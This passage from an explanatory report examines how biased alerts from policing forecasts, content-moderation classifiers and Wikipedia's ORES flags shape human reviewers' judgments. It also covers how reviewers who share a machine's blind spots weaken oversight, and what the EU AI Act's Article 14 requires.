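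The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in both areas. If an officer searches more people in area A because she already suspects them, she will find more crime there per visit, and the correction will not remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, though they acknowledge that real reporting is uneven.

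Filtering the data also doesn't change the officer's memory of finding nine crimes in A and about one in B. If the department then withdraws the software and lets her choose where to patrol, she may go to A nine times as often as B because she remembers finding more crime there. She would again find far more crime in A, and the loop would continue without the software. This is an inference from the model and from experiments on how people judge by counting cases. Nobody seems to have tested it on officers whose department stopped using a forecasting system.

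Her memory might also fade, or improve as calls from residents took her to B, where she would see crime that the forecasts had missed. A new officer would start without the old pattern, unless colleagues told her which streets to watch. Written records can also preserve a pattern. According to the Chicago complaint, police policy required districts to include gunshot alerts in the statistical summaries that help decide where officers go. A department that switches off a system but keeps planning from those summaries could continue to follow its old alerts.

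Officers who ignore forecasts can weaken the loop, depending on where they go instead. Suppose the officer in the 10% and 11% example follows the urn on half her days and tosses a coin to choose an area on the rest. Her records then settle at about 55% for B, close to the correct 52%, instead of climbing to 100%. The coin toss works because it doesn't depend on past patrols. But if she relies on her own experience instead of the forecast, and most of it comes from places where earlier forecasts sent her, she may patrol mostly the same streets.

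## Content moderators and the queues that software fills

A content moderator at a large platform mostly reviews posts that software selects for her. She has less chance than a patrol officer of coming across cases the software missed, because an officer can ignore a forecast and drive down a different street.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Software scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform decides what happens at each score. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company may automatically remove a post if its software scores a violation as nearly certain, and ranks less certain cases for people to review. Users can also report posts. Meta settles some of those reports with software alone and ranks the rest by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules.

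Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* adds that software sends each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. A reviewer then decides whether the post breaks a policy and, if it does, records which one.

Smaller sites can buy the scores from a commercial service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to use them. A site can show moderators the scores as guidance, send them only the posts that score close to the cut-off, or let the software act alone.

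Suppose a platform's software removes every post it scores at 90% or more and sends those between 40% and 90% to moderators. A moderator will not see the removed posts, which include the software's highest-scoring false alarms, unless someone appeals. She will not see posts below 40%, which include the violations it missed, unless somebody reports them. She also won't see reports that software has closed, or posts too far down the queue for anyone to reach. She can learn how often the software is right about the posts she reviews, but not about the rest.

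Meta is now replacing people with language models in much of this work. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the models had taken over about half of the company's requests for human review that year, while people still usually handled appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays the plan to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year. Moderators who handle only appeals see only disputed decisions, an even less representative sample.

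Routing by language limits what a moderator can learn from her queue. If she reviews only Arabic posts, she can't compare her queue with a Hebrew one, though a manager who sees both totals might draw a false conclusion from them. Dialects of one language are more likely to share a queue, so a moderator could learn to associate violations with one dialect.

### Which posts the software gets wrong

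The best-known evidence concerns African American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of the dialect with toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

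Newer models still have the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen models called the second version toxic more often, and the average gap was nine percentage points. This part of the study used only 20 pairs, which Törnberg made by applying a list of dialect features, so the gap may differ for real posts.

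*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) points out that a difference in scores becomes a difference in treatment once a platform sets a cut-off. It found that one widely used model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. If a post scored 30% in standard English and 1.8 times as much, 54%, in African American English, only the second version would enter the queue on the platform above. A large enough bias can also prevent moderators from seeing the software's mistakes. If the scores were 52% and 94%, a moderator would review the first version, but the software would remove the second before she saw it.

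The skew also depends on which software a site uses. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024, partly on a collection of indirect hate speech that an AI had helped write. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were. On the same collection, Perspective API, a scoring service from another part of Google's parent company, wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless posts but missed 75% of hateful ones. Moderators whose sites use different services could therefore get very different impressions from the same posts.

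Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, remain especially difficult to moderate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight language-model systems with the judgments of people from the communities concerned on 300 posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and nearly all scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its makers designed it for conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts.

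Some evidence also suggests that language models do not generally flag text just because it mentions a minority. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four models sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Differences in false alarms between groups, which had appeared in the full test, largely disappeared. They had come mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the full test included for only some groups. Hartmann and colleagues had found that the commercial services often reacted to the names of groups, so newer models may have improved on this while still misjudging how some groups speak.

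Wang and Song found that two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, even though all four were more than 95% accurate averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. The two models tended to explain the statements about women as personal dislike of an individual. A moderator would see the missed posts only if somebody reported them, so she could come to think hatred of women is rarer than it is.

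### Flags and suspicion on Wikipedia

Even skewed software might make moderators fairer if its flags replace a worse way of choosing whom to check, such as moderators' own suspicions. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) tested this on Wikipedia, where volunteers review one another's edits and can revert (undo) them.

A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to damage a Wikipedia article. An optional tool, RCFilters, puts a coloured mark beside edits whose scores pass certain cut-offs. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Volunteers see the orange and red marks by default and can turn on the yellow ones. The same list shows whether an editor has an account and, if so, whether they have written a profile, or user page. Volunteers often treat the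 lack of either as a warning sign.

The researchers used data from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They compared edits that scored within 0.03 below each cut-off with edits that scored within 0.03 above it. These edits should be almost equally likely to be damaging, but only those on one side of the cut-off are flagged. A jump in reverts at the cut-off is therefore good evidence that the flag caused it. The researchers counted an edit as reverted if another person undid it within 48 hours, and they excluded bot edits.

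On English Wikipedia, the chance of a revert jumped from about 6% to 17% at the yellow cut-off, from 25% to 47% at the orange one, and from 73% to 80% at the red one. These figures include reviewers who did not use the tool, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

| Chance of a revert | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow flag, no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
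| Yellow flag, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange flag, no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange flag, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow flag, registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow flag, registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Among edits with scores near the yellow cut-off, volunteers were about three times as likely to revert an unregistered editor as a registered one when the edit had no flag, but only 1.3 times as likely when it had a yellow flag. The orange flag also narrowed the gap. At the red cut-off, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but some Wikipedias have bots that revert edits at this level, so the result is weaker evidence of how people respond to flags.

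The result was the opposite for registered editors without a user page, many of whom are new. The yellow flag raised their chance of a revert much more than it did for editors with a page, which widened the gap between the two groups. The researchers found no clear difference at the other cut-offs. They suggest that volunteers may not have been especially suspicious of these editors to begin with. The figures fit that explanation, since the two groups had similar chances of a revert before the flag, so it had little unfairness to correct.

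Flags may also have made some decisions more accurate. The researchers called a revert controversial if a third person later undid it. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange cut-off and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. They found no such change for editors without user pages.

This is evidence against the fear that flags always add to human bias, but the gap narrowed because volunteers reverted more edits by registered editors, not because they reverted fewer by unregistered ones. ORES also overestimated the damage that unregistered editors did, so their edits were less likely to be damaging than registered editors' edits with the same score. Even equal revert rates would therefore have been too harsh on unregistered editors.

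The study also measures how volunteers respond to flags, but it doesn't measure carry-over. If months of flags had made volunteers more suspicious of people without an account, they would have reverted more of their edits on both sides of the cut-off. The jump between the two sides could have stayed the same, in which case the method would not have detected the change. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tried comparing Wikipedia before and after ORES arrived, but revert rates varied too much over time to give a clear answer.

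### Whether moderators' own standards move

None of the audits tested moderators, and the Wikipedia study did not ask volunteers what they believed. The closest studies concern people who label posts for research. Sap and colleagues found that these annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. This shows that beliefs influence labels, but it leaves open whether labelling changes beliefs.

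*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task involved no social groups, so the study gives evidence on when people follow an AI but not on whether they learn social bias from it.

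It does suggest that small differences in effort can matter. At Meta, a moderator who finds a violation has to record which policy the post violates, which could make her slightly more likely to leave it up. A system that required her to justify rejecting a flag would make her more likely to take it down.

If software removes the clearest violations, the violations that reach a moderator will be milder on average. The earlier experiments on prevalence suggest that she might then start to treat milder posts as violations, much as people called more ambiguous dots blue in Levari and colleagues' experiment. Feedback could push her the other way. If she learns only about successful appeals against removals, she finds out about her false alarms but not her misses.

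Journalists' accounts can suggest where to look for changes in moderators' judgment, but this year's accounts of Meta mostly concern its software and staff cuts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Guardian interviews in which employees said that AI systems misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams had lost up to half their staff. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Neither the employees nor Meta say whether the remaining moderators have started to judge posts as the software does.

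People may also come to distrust a system that flags too much. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), people said they would not remove 91.3% of the content that guardrails, the filters that screen AI models' inputs and outputs, had flagged. A moderator with a queue like that might learn to dismiss flags, as many clinicians do, instead of adopting the software's standard.

### How a moderator's judgment enters the next classifier

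Meta trains its software on every decision its reviewers make, so if moderators have learned a false pattern from one version, their decisions can pass it to the next. Police records can feed back into crime forecasts in a similar way, but in moderation the human judgments themselves become the training data. A moderator's mistake can therefore affect the software even if she sees the same posts as before. A neural network can also amplify a small bias in its labels, as Glickman and Sharot's did with sad faces.

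Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, modelled this kind of loop for search engines and recommendation systems. In each round, the software selects items, people label them, and the software learns from the labels before selecting again. The chance that a person sees item x is

p(x | h) = (1 − ε) p_seen(x | h) + ε q(x)

Here h is what the software has learned so far, p_seen is the selection it makes based on h, q is a random selection from everything available, and ε is the share of items that come from q.

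If ε is zero and the software shows people only the items it predicts are relevant, their labels can correct it when it wrongly selects an item but not when it wrongly rejects one, because nobody labels the rejected items. Nasraoui and Shafto call the items a person is very unlikely to see a "human blind spot". In moderation, user reports bring some of these posts to moderators, although the people who report posts are not a random sample of users.

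The model also covers software that sends people the items it is least sure of. This case is closer to a moderation queue from which the platform has already removed the near-certain violations. The software can then learn about borderline posts, but when it confidently removes an acceptable post or leaves up a violation, the mistake stays hidden unless somebody appeals or reports it.

A simple example shows what moderators add to the loop. A platform has 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, A and B, and 100 posts in each dialect break the rules. Moderators can review 200 posts per round. The first version of the software sends them 120 posts from A and 80 from B, and half of those from each dialect are violations. Each new version divides the 200 places between the dialects in proportion to the violations that moderators confirmed in the previous round, and half the posts it sends are still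 violations.

| Posts from A and B | Moderators judge correctly | Moderators have learned to suspect A | Moderators have learned to doubt flags on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First queue | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 |
| Violations they confirm | 60 and 40 | 80 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Second queue | 120 and 80 | 133 and 67 | 100 and 100 |
| Violations they confirm | 60 and 40 | 89 and 33 | 33 and 50 |
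| Third queue | 120 and 80 | 145 and 55 | 80 and 120 |

The moderators in the middle column confirm every real violation, but also a third of the harmless posts from A. After two rounds, A's share of the queue has risen from 60% to 73%. The moderators in the last column wrongly reject a third of the real violations from A. This mistake happens to make the second queue even, but they keep making it, so the third queue is skewed against B.

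Even perfect moderators don't remove the original skew in this example, because the software found 60 of the violations in A and only 40 in B, and nobody labelled the rest. They would do better if the skew came from false alarms, because a new version of the software could learn from their rejections to raise fewer of them. Real classifiers learn from the words in a post instead of allotting places in the queue to dialects, so the change from one round to the next could be much smaller or larger than in the table.

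Sap and colleagues showed part of this loop when they found that bias in people's labels passed into the models trained on those labels. The loop would be complete if those people had learned their bias from an earlier classifier, but the evidence does not show that they had.

### When the software goes away

None of the studies described here tested moderators after taking their flags away. There is therefore no measurement of carry-over to compare with the tissue experiments, and no good basis for saying how long moderators would keep a standard they had learned from the flags.

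Geiger and Halfaker wrote in 2013 about Wikipedia's quality control without bots. But when a bot that reverts vandalism by itself stops, people must take over its work. Slower reverts during an outage would therefore show how much the site depended on the bot, not what volunteers had learned from it.

Perspective API is closing, which could offer another chance to see what moderators retain from a tool's flags after they stop using it. The service handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and Hartmann and colleagues list the New York Times among its users. Chance and Chang describe platforms replacing it with language models. Moderators who move straight to new software will start learning from its flags before anyone can see what they retained from the old ones. A site would have to leave some moderators without scores for a while and give them the same posts as colleagues who had never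 used the service.

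## What learned patterns do to the quality of human oversight

Many organisations keep a person in an automated process to catch the machine's errors. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because of poor implementation or because the person lacks control over the system (EDPS, 2025). Learned patterns can also weaken oversight, because even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may miss the machine's errors if she has learned to make the same ones.

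### Errors that the reviewer and the machine share

Suppose a machine and a reviewer both examine every case, and either can flag a case as harmful. The machine misses 20% of harmful cases. If the reviewer also misses 20%, and her misses are independent of the machine's, she will miss 20% of the cases it missed, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful cases go undetected. If past alerts have taught her to miss 60% of the cases the machine misses, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% go undetected.

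Her own accuracy may not have fallen. If working with the machine has also made her better at the cases it detects, so that she now misses only 10% of those, she would still miss 20% of harmful cases overall. The table compares her with a reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's, and with one who has learned only what the machine gets right.

| Out of 1,000 harmful cases | Independent errors | Learned the machine's strengths and blind spots | Learned only its strengths |
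|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misses | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewer misses | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Both miss | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Reviewer catches after the machine misses | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Reviewer and machine agree | 680 | 840 | 800 |

If m and r are the shares that the machine and the reviewer miss, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the undetected share is

mr + φ √[m(1 − m) r(1 − r)]

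With both miss rates at 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% plus 16% times φ. The reviewer with the blind spots has a φ of 0.5. At a φ of 1, she would miss exactly what the machine misses.

A more accurate reviewer can be a worse overseer. If the machine misses 20% of harmful cases, a reviewer who misses only 10%, all of them among the machine's misses, leaves 10% undetected, while one who misses 30% independently of the machine leaves 6%. An employer who chose between them on a general test of skill would pick the first, who lets more harmful cases through.

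The 60% is an assumption, and it is higher than any rate in the tissue experiments. Medical students who had worked with the biased AI misjudged 26% of the samples it got wrong, while students who had never used it misjudged 1%. If a machine missed 20% of harmful cases and reviewers missed 26% of those, 5.2% of all harmful cases would go undetected, compared with 0.2% if reviewers missed 1%.

A reviewer's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent of the machine's, even if the reviewer has never used it, because some cases are hard for everybody. For example, both the software and a trained reviewer can misread a blurred photograph. A large overlap in errors therefore does not prove that the reviewer learned them from the machine.

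Many reviewers see only what the machine flags, so they cannot catch its misses. They can still reject its false alarms, but they do so less often when they share the machine's errors. In the face-matching example, the software raised 12 false alarms a week on images of women. A colleague who confirms 16% of false matches would let about two of them through, while an operator who has learned to confirm 31% would let through nearly four.

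### Why agreement and override rates mislead

An employer rarely knows which harmful cases everyone missed, so it may judge oversight by how often reviewers agree with the machine. In the table, agreement rises from 68% to 84% as the reviewer learns to miss the same cases as the machine, while the number of undetected cases triples. A manager who saw only the agreement rate could easily conclude that the reviewer and the machine had both improved.

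Rising agreement with the machine sometimes means the reviewer has improved. In this example, the reviewer who has learned only the machine's strengths agrees with it 80% of the time, up from 68%, because she now detects more of what it detects. She also misses far fewer cases when she works alone. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates of moving dots, so this kind of useful learning does happen. But agreement alone cannot distinguish useful learning from harmful learning, and here the less useful reviewer agrees with the machine slightly more often.

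Override rates have the same weakness, because an override is a recorded disagreement. Disagreements fall from 320 to 160 for the reviewer with the blind spots and to 200 for the one without them. The important number is how often each reviewer catches something the machine missed, which halves for the first and stays the same for the second. The employer has to know which overrides were right to count those catches.

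Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can do the job, though most of the evidence suggests they cannot. They therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a person appears to be in control. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

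The first flaw he describes mostly concerns people who follow a machine's advice when they should not. Learned patterns make it harder to fix. An agency can stop a reviewer from copying the machine's output by having her decide before she sees it, but this does little good if her first judgment already matches the machine's.

Human overseers do sometimes catch errors by automated systems, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) cites cases in which they did. It also notes the irony that organisations often buy a system to overcome the failings of human experts and then ask those experts to supervise it. But as the example of the 30% reviewer showed, a person who is worse than the machine can still be a valuable check on it if she fails on different cases.

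### Looking for the machine's errors

Langer and colleagues treat oversight as signal detection, with the machine's errors as the targets. A good machine rarely errs, and people tend to miss rare targets. Suppose an overseer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 for the machine's errors and considers a missed error and a needless report equally bad. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the best threshold lets her catch 46% of its errors. If it is wrong in 1%, the best threshold is so strict that she catches only 10%. The better machine still leaves fewer errors uncaught, 0.9 per 100 cases instead of 5.4, but she contributes much less.

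A learned pattern damages oversight differently, by removing the overseer's main evidence that the machine is wrong, which is a conflict between its output and her own reading of the case. If she has adopted the machine's threshold for one group, that conflict disappears in just those cases where the threshold is wrong. The same shift that changes how she judges cases therefore also keeps her from seeing the machine's errors.

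An overseer who has learned the machine's pattern may notice every cue and still interpret it according to that pattern. This is easy to confuse with inattention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight that builds on the same theory, lists the ability to notice relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring, and names poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in attention, motivation or training as obstacles.

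Unfairness is harder to detect than inaccuracy because it seldom shows in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) uses an example from Langer and colleagues. The maker of a hiring system says every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule, but an overseer may reasonably decide the process was fair.

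One batch this small is weak evidence, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the numbers equal. Over 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would mean 100 fewer invitations for women, which chance would almost never produce. But as that evidence accumulates, an overseer who sees three women and four men invited in batch after batch may come to regard the difference as normal and become less ready to treat it as evidence.

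People also seem to catch some kinds of error more readily than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a randomised experiment, education experts corrected deliberately inaccurate scores on student work. When the score was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. The supposed source made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient, so an audit that tested overseers only with lenient errors would have found no extra deference to AI.

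### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email, and some ask a person for permission before certain steps. The person oversees the agent by approving or refusing these requests, nearly all of which may be harmless.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the person's d′ is again 2. To make as few mistakes as possible, she would approve almost everything and stop less than 1% of the harmful requests. If letting a harmful request through were 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, she should stop 84% of the harmful requests, but she would also refuse about 160 harmless requests for every harmful one that arrived. Keeping that up would take unusual discipline, because day to day she would seem to herself to be getting in the way for no reason.

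The reviewer's approval rate would reveal little about whether she was still reading the requests carefully. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%. The clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied overrode nearly all of their drug warnings, which shows how routine overriding can become, although many of those overrides were probably correct.

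A reviewer who grows careless about every request is showing something closer to alert fatigue than to a learned pattern. She has learned a pattern if she grows careless only about the types of request that have always been harmless, such as deleting temporary files. This is often sensible because it saves her attention for more unusual requests, but it fails when a harmful request looks like a familiar one.

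### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI by recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

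Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Professionals' choices | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No detectable preference | Bias not reduced |
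| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. They did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

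An override rate of around 45% would look like vigorous oversight on a manager's report. The outcome can still be biased because the overrides did not single out the unfair advice. Suppose a professional follows the AI in one pair out of ten and chooses independently of its advice in the other nine. She will agree with it 55% of the time, and the pairs in which she follows it will always push her results toward the AI's bias.

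In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, by contrast, about 90% of choices matched those of a severely biased AI. The candidates in that experiment were equally qualified, while the professionals could see differences in education, income and interviews. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude from this experiment that rules requiring a human in the loop fail to deal with AI's influence on that human. The professionals followed the AI far less, but their results also support this conclusion.

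The professionals also had a reason to accept the discriminatory advice. The generic model was about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one, though both figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of them described their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

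The experiment gives some evidence against licensing, because professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. However, they never worked without the AI after using it, so the study shows how they responded to its advice but not whether they learned from it.

### The reviewer as auditor and as stand-in

An employer that suspects its software of bias may ask experienced reviewers to label a sample of cases and then compare the software's output with their labels. The auditor treats these labels as the correct answers (the "ground truth"). If the reviewers learned from the software, their labels will share some of its bias, and the audit will miss that part.

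The reviewer with the blind spots finds 800 of the 1,000 harmful cases, and the machine flagged 720 of those. An auditor who trusts the reviewer's labels will calculate a sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 80%. The independent reviewer also finds 800 cases, but the machine flagged 640 of them, which gives the correct 80%.

A more careful auditor might estimate how many cases both the machine and the reviewer missed. If their errors are independent, the total number of harmful cases is the number the machine found times the number the reviewer found, divided by the number they both found. For the independent reviewer, this gives 800 × 800 ÷ 640 = 1,000, which correctly implies that 40 cases went undetected. For the reviewer with the blind spots, it gives 889. She and the machine together found 880, so the auditor would conclude that they both missed only nine cases, when they actually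 missed 120.

The audit can also reproduce a false belief about groups. In the benefits office, each group had 50 frauds, and the software found 40 in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose two auditors each use a reviewer who makes no false accusations. The first reviewer never worked with the software and finds 80% of the frauds in each group. The second misses 10% of the frauds the software detected and 60% of those the software missed. The first auditor would count 40 frauds in each group, while the second would count 40 in group A and 30 in group B and wrongly conclude that group A had more fraud.

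| Audit of the benefits software | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of frauds | 50 | 50 |
| True sensitivity of the software | 80% | 40% |
| Frauds found by a reviewer who never used it | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity calculated from her labels | 80% | 40% |
| Frauds found by a reviewer who learned from it | 40 | 30 |
| Sensitivity calculated from her labels | 90% | 60% |

The reviewer who learned from the software makes it look better for both groups. She reviewed every claim without the software's help, yet she also seems to confirm that fraud is a third more common in A. The office might accept this as the independent check on base rates that it needed.

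If the office switches the software off and relies on her alone, the same figures imply that she misses 10 of the 50 frauds in A and 20 of the 50 in B, while a colleague without the learned pattern would miss 10 in each. This might be tolerable after an ordinary breakdown, because she is still good at finding what the software found. It is more serious if the office withdrew the software because it was missing fraud in B, since the office is then relying on her to correct a fault she partly shares. If she has also lost skill through disuse, she will miss more in both groups.

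### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

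Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. An earlier opinion from the European Parliament went further, warning that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and may miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, omit that warning.

The automation bias clause, as worded, does not cover carry-over. It concerns over-reliance on a system's output, but a reviewer who applies the system's pattern to a case it has never assessed is relying on her own judgment. Once the employer withdraws the system, Article 14 no longer applies, because the system is not in use. Discrimination law still applies to her decisions, but it does not require anyone to check whether she learned the pattern behind them from a machine.

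Article 14 may apply to learned patterns while the system is still in use. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article requires oversight to be effective, so a provider cannot comply merely by telling overseers that automation bias exists. If courts accept that argument, a reviewer who makes the same errors as the system would be a problem under the article, however she came to make them. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, which could include which groups it serves badly.

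Two other parts of the article depend on people having kept their own judgment. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system altogether, after which somebody may have to decide the cases without it. And for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 16% of false matches, independently of the other, both will confirm 2.6%. If both have learned from the same software to confirm 31%, the figure is at least 9.6%, and higher if they tend to accept the same ones. (The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.)

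The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly. Its clause on automation bias addresses only providers, although the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the workload, training and feedback that affect this bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement could plausibly include a duty about automation bias. The case for involving deployers is even stronger for learned patterns, because a provider cannot see what a reviewer does after months of alerts or after the system is no longer in use.

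Awareness could also lead reviewers to reject too much of the AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage this, since the consequences of those errors fall on deployers and the people they judge. A general warning about the AI's output also does not help a reviewer identify which of her own opinions came from it. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They note that current laws rely on human supervisors, who can acquire an AI's biases, but do not define what adequate supervision requires.

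Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision seldom shows automation bias and that courts would probably rely on experts, who could look at records such as the time a reviewer spent on each case. That might expose someone who approves each case in two seconds, but a reviewer who has learned the machine's pattern could examine each case carefully, write a sincere explanation and leave a record that looks exemplary.

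These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays to the technical standards that companies need to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

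The delay gives regulators time to decide how to test for effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. A checklist could confirm that a provider had warned reviewers about automation bias, but a regulator would have to test the reviewers on cases the machine gets wrong to find out whether they share its blind spots.

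## Ways to measure and limit what operators learn from alerts

Testing reviewers on cases the machine gets wrong cannot show whether they learned its errors from it. To measure what reviewers learn from the machine, researchers need to control who has access to it and when, and include a comparison group that never has access. Wang and Baiocchi describe how to run such a trial.

### Four effects and what each one compares

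Y(past, now) is operators' average result at a given time, where "past" and "now" are each 1 if they had the software in that period and 0 if they did not. For example, Y(1, 0) is the average result for operators who had the software until now and have just lost it.

| Effect | Symbol | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Always having the software, compared with never having it |
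| Immediate | δ | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Using it for the first time |
| Habituation | Δ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | What past use adds for people who have it now |
| Skilling | λ | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | What past use leaves behind in people who have just lost it |

The skilling effect is a carry-over effect. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ), so reporting only the global effect of a trial can hide that a tool helps at first and then helps less each month.

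When alerts are skewed, researchers also have to calculate each effect separately for each group. Suppose a trial in the benefits office, with equal numbers of honest claims from both groups, gave these results.

| Honest claims wrongly judged fraudulent | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never had the software | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Operators using it for the first time | 14% | 8% | 11% |
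| Operators who have always had it | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Operators who have just lost it | 15% | 5% | 10% |

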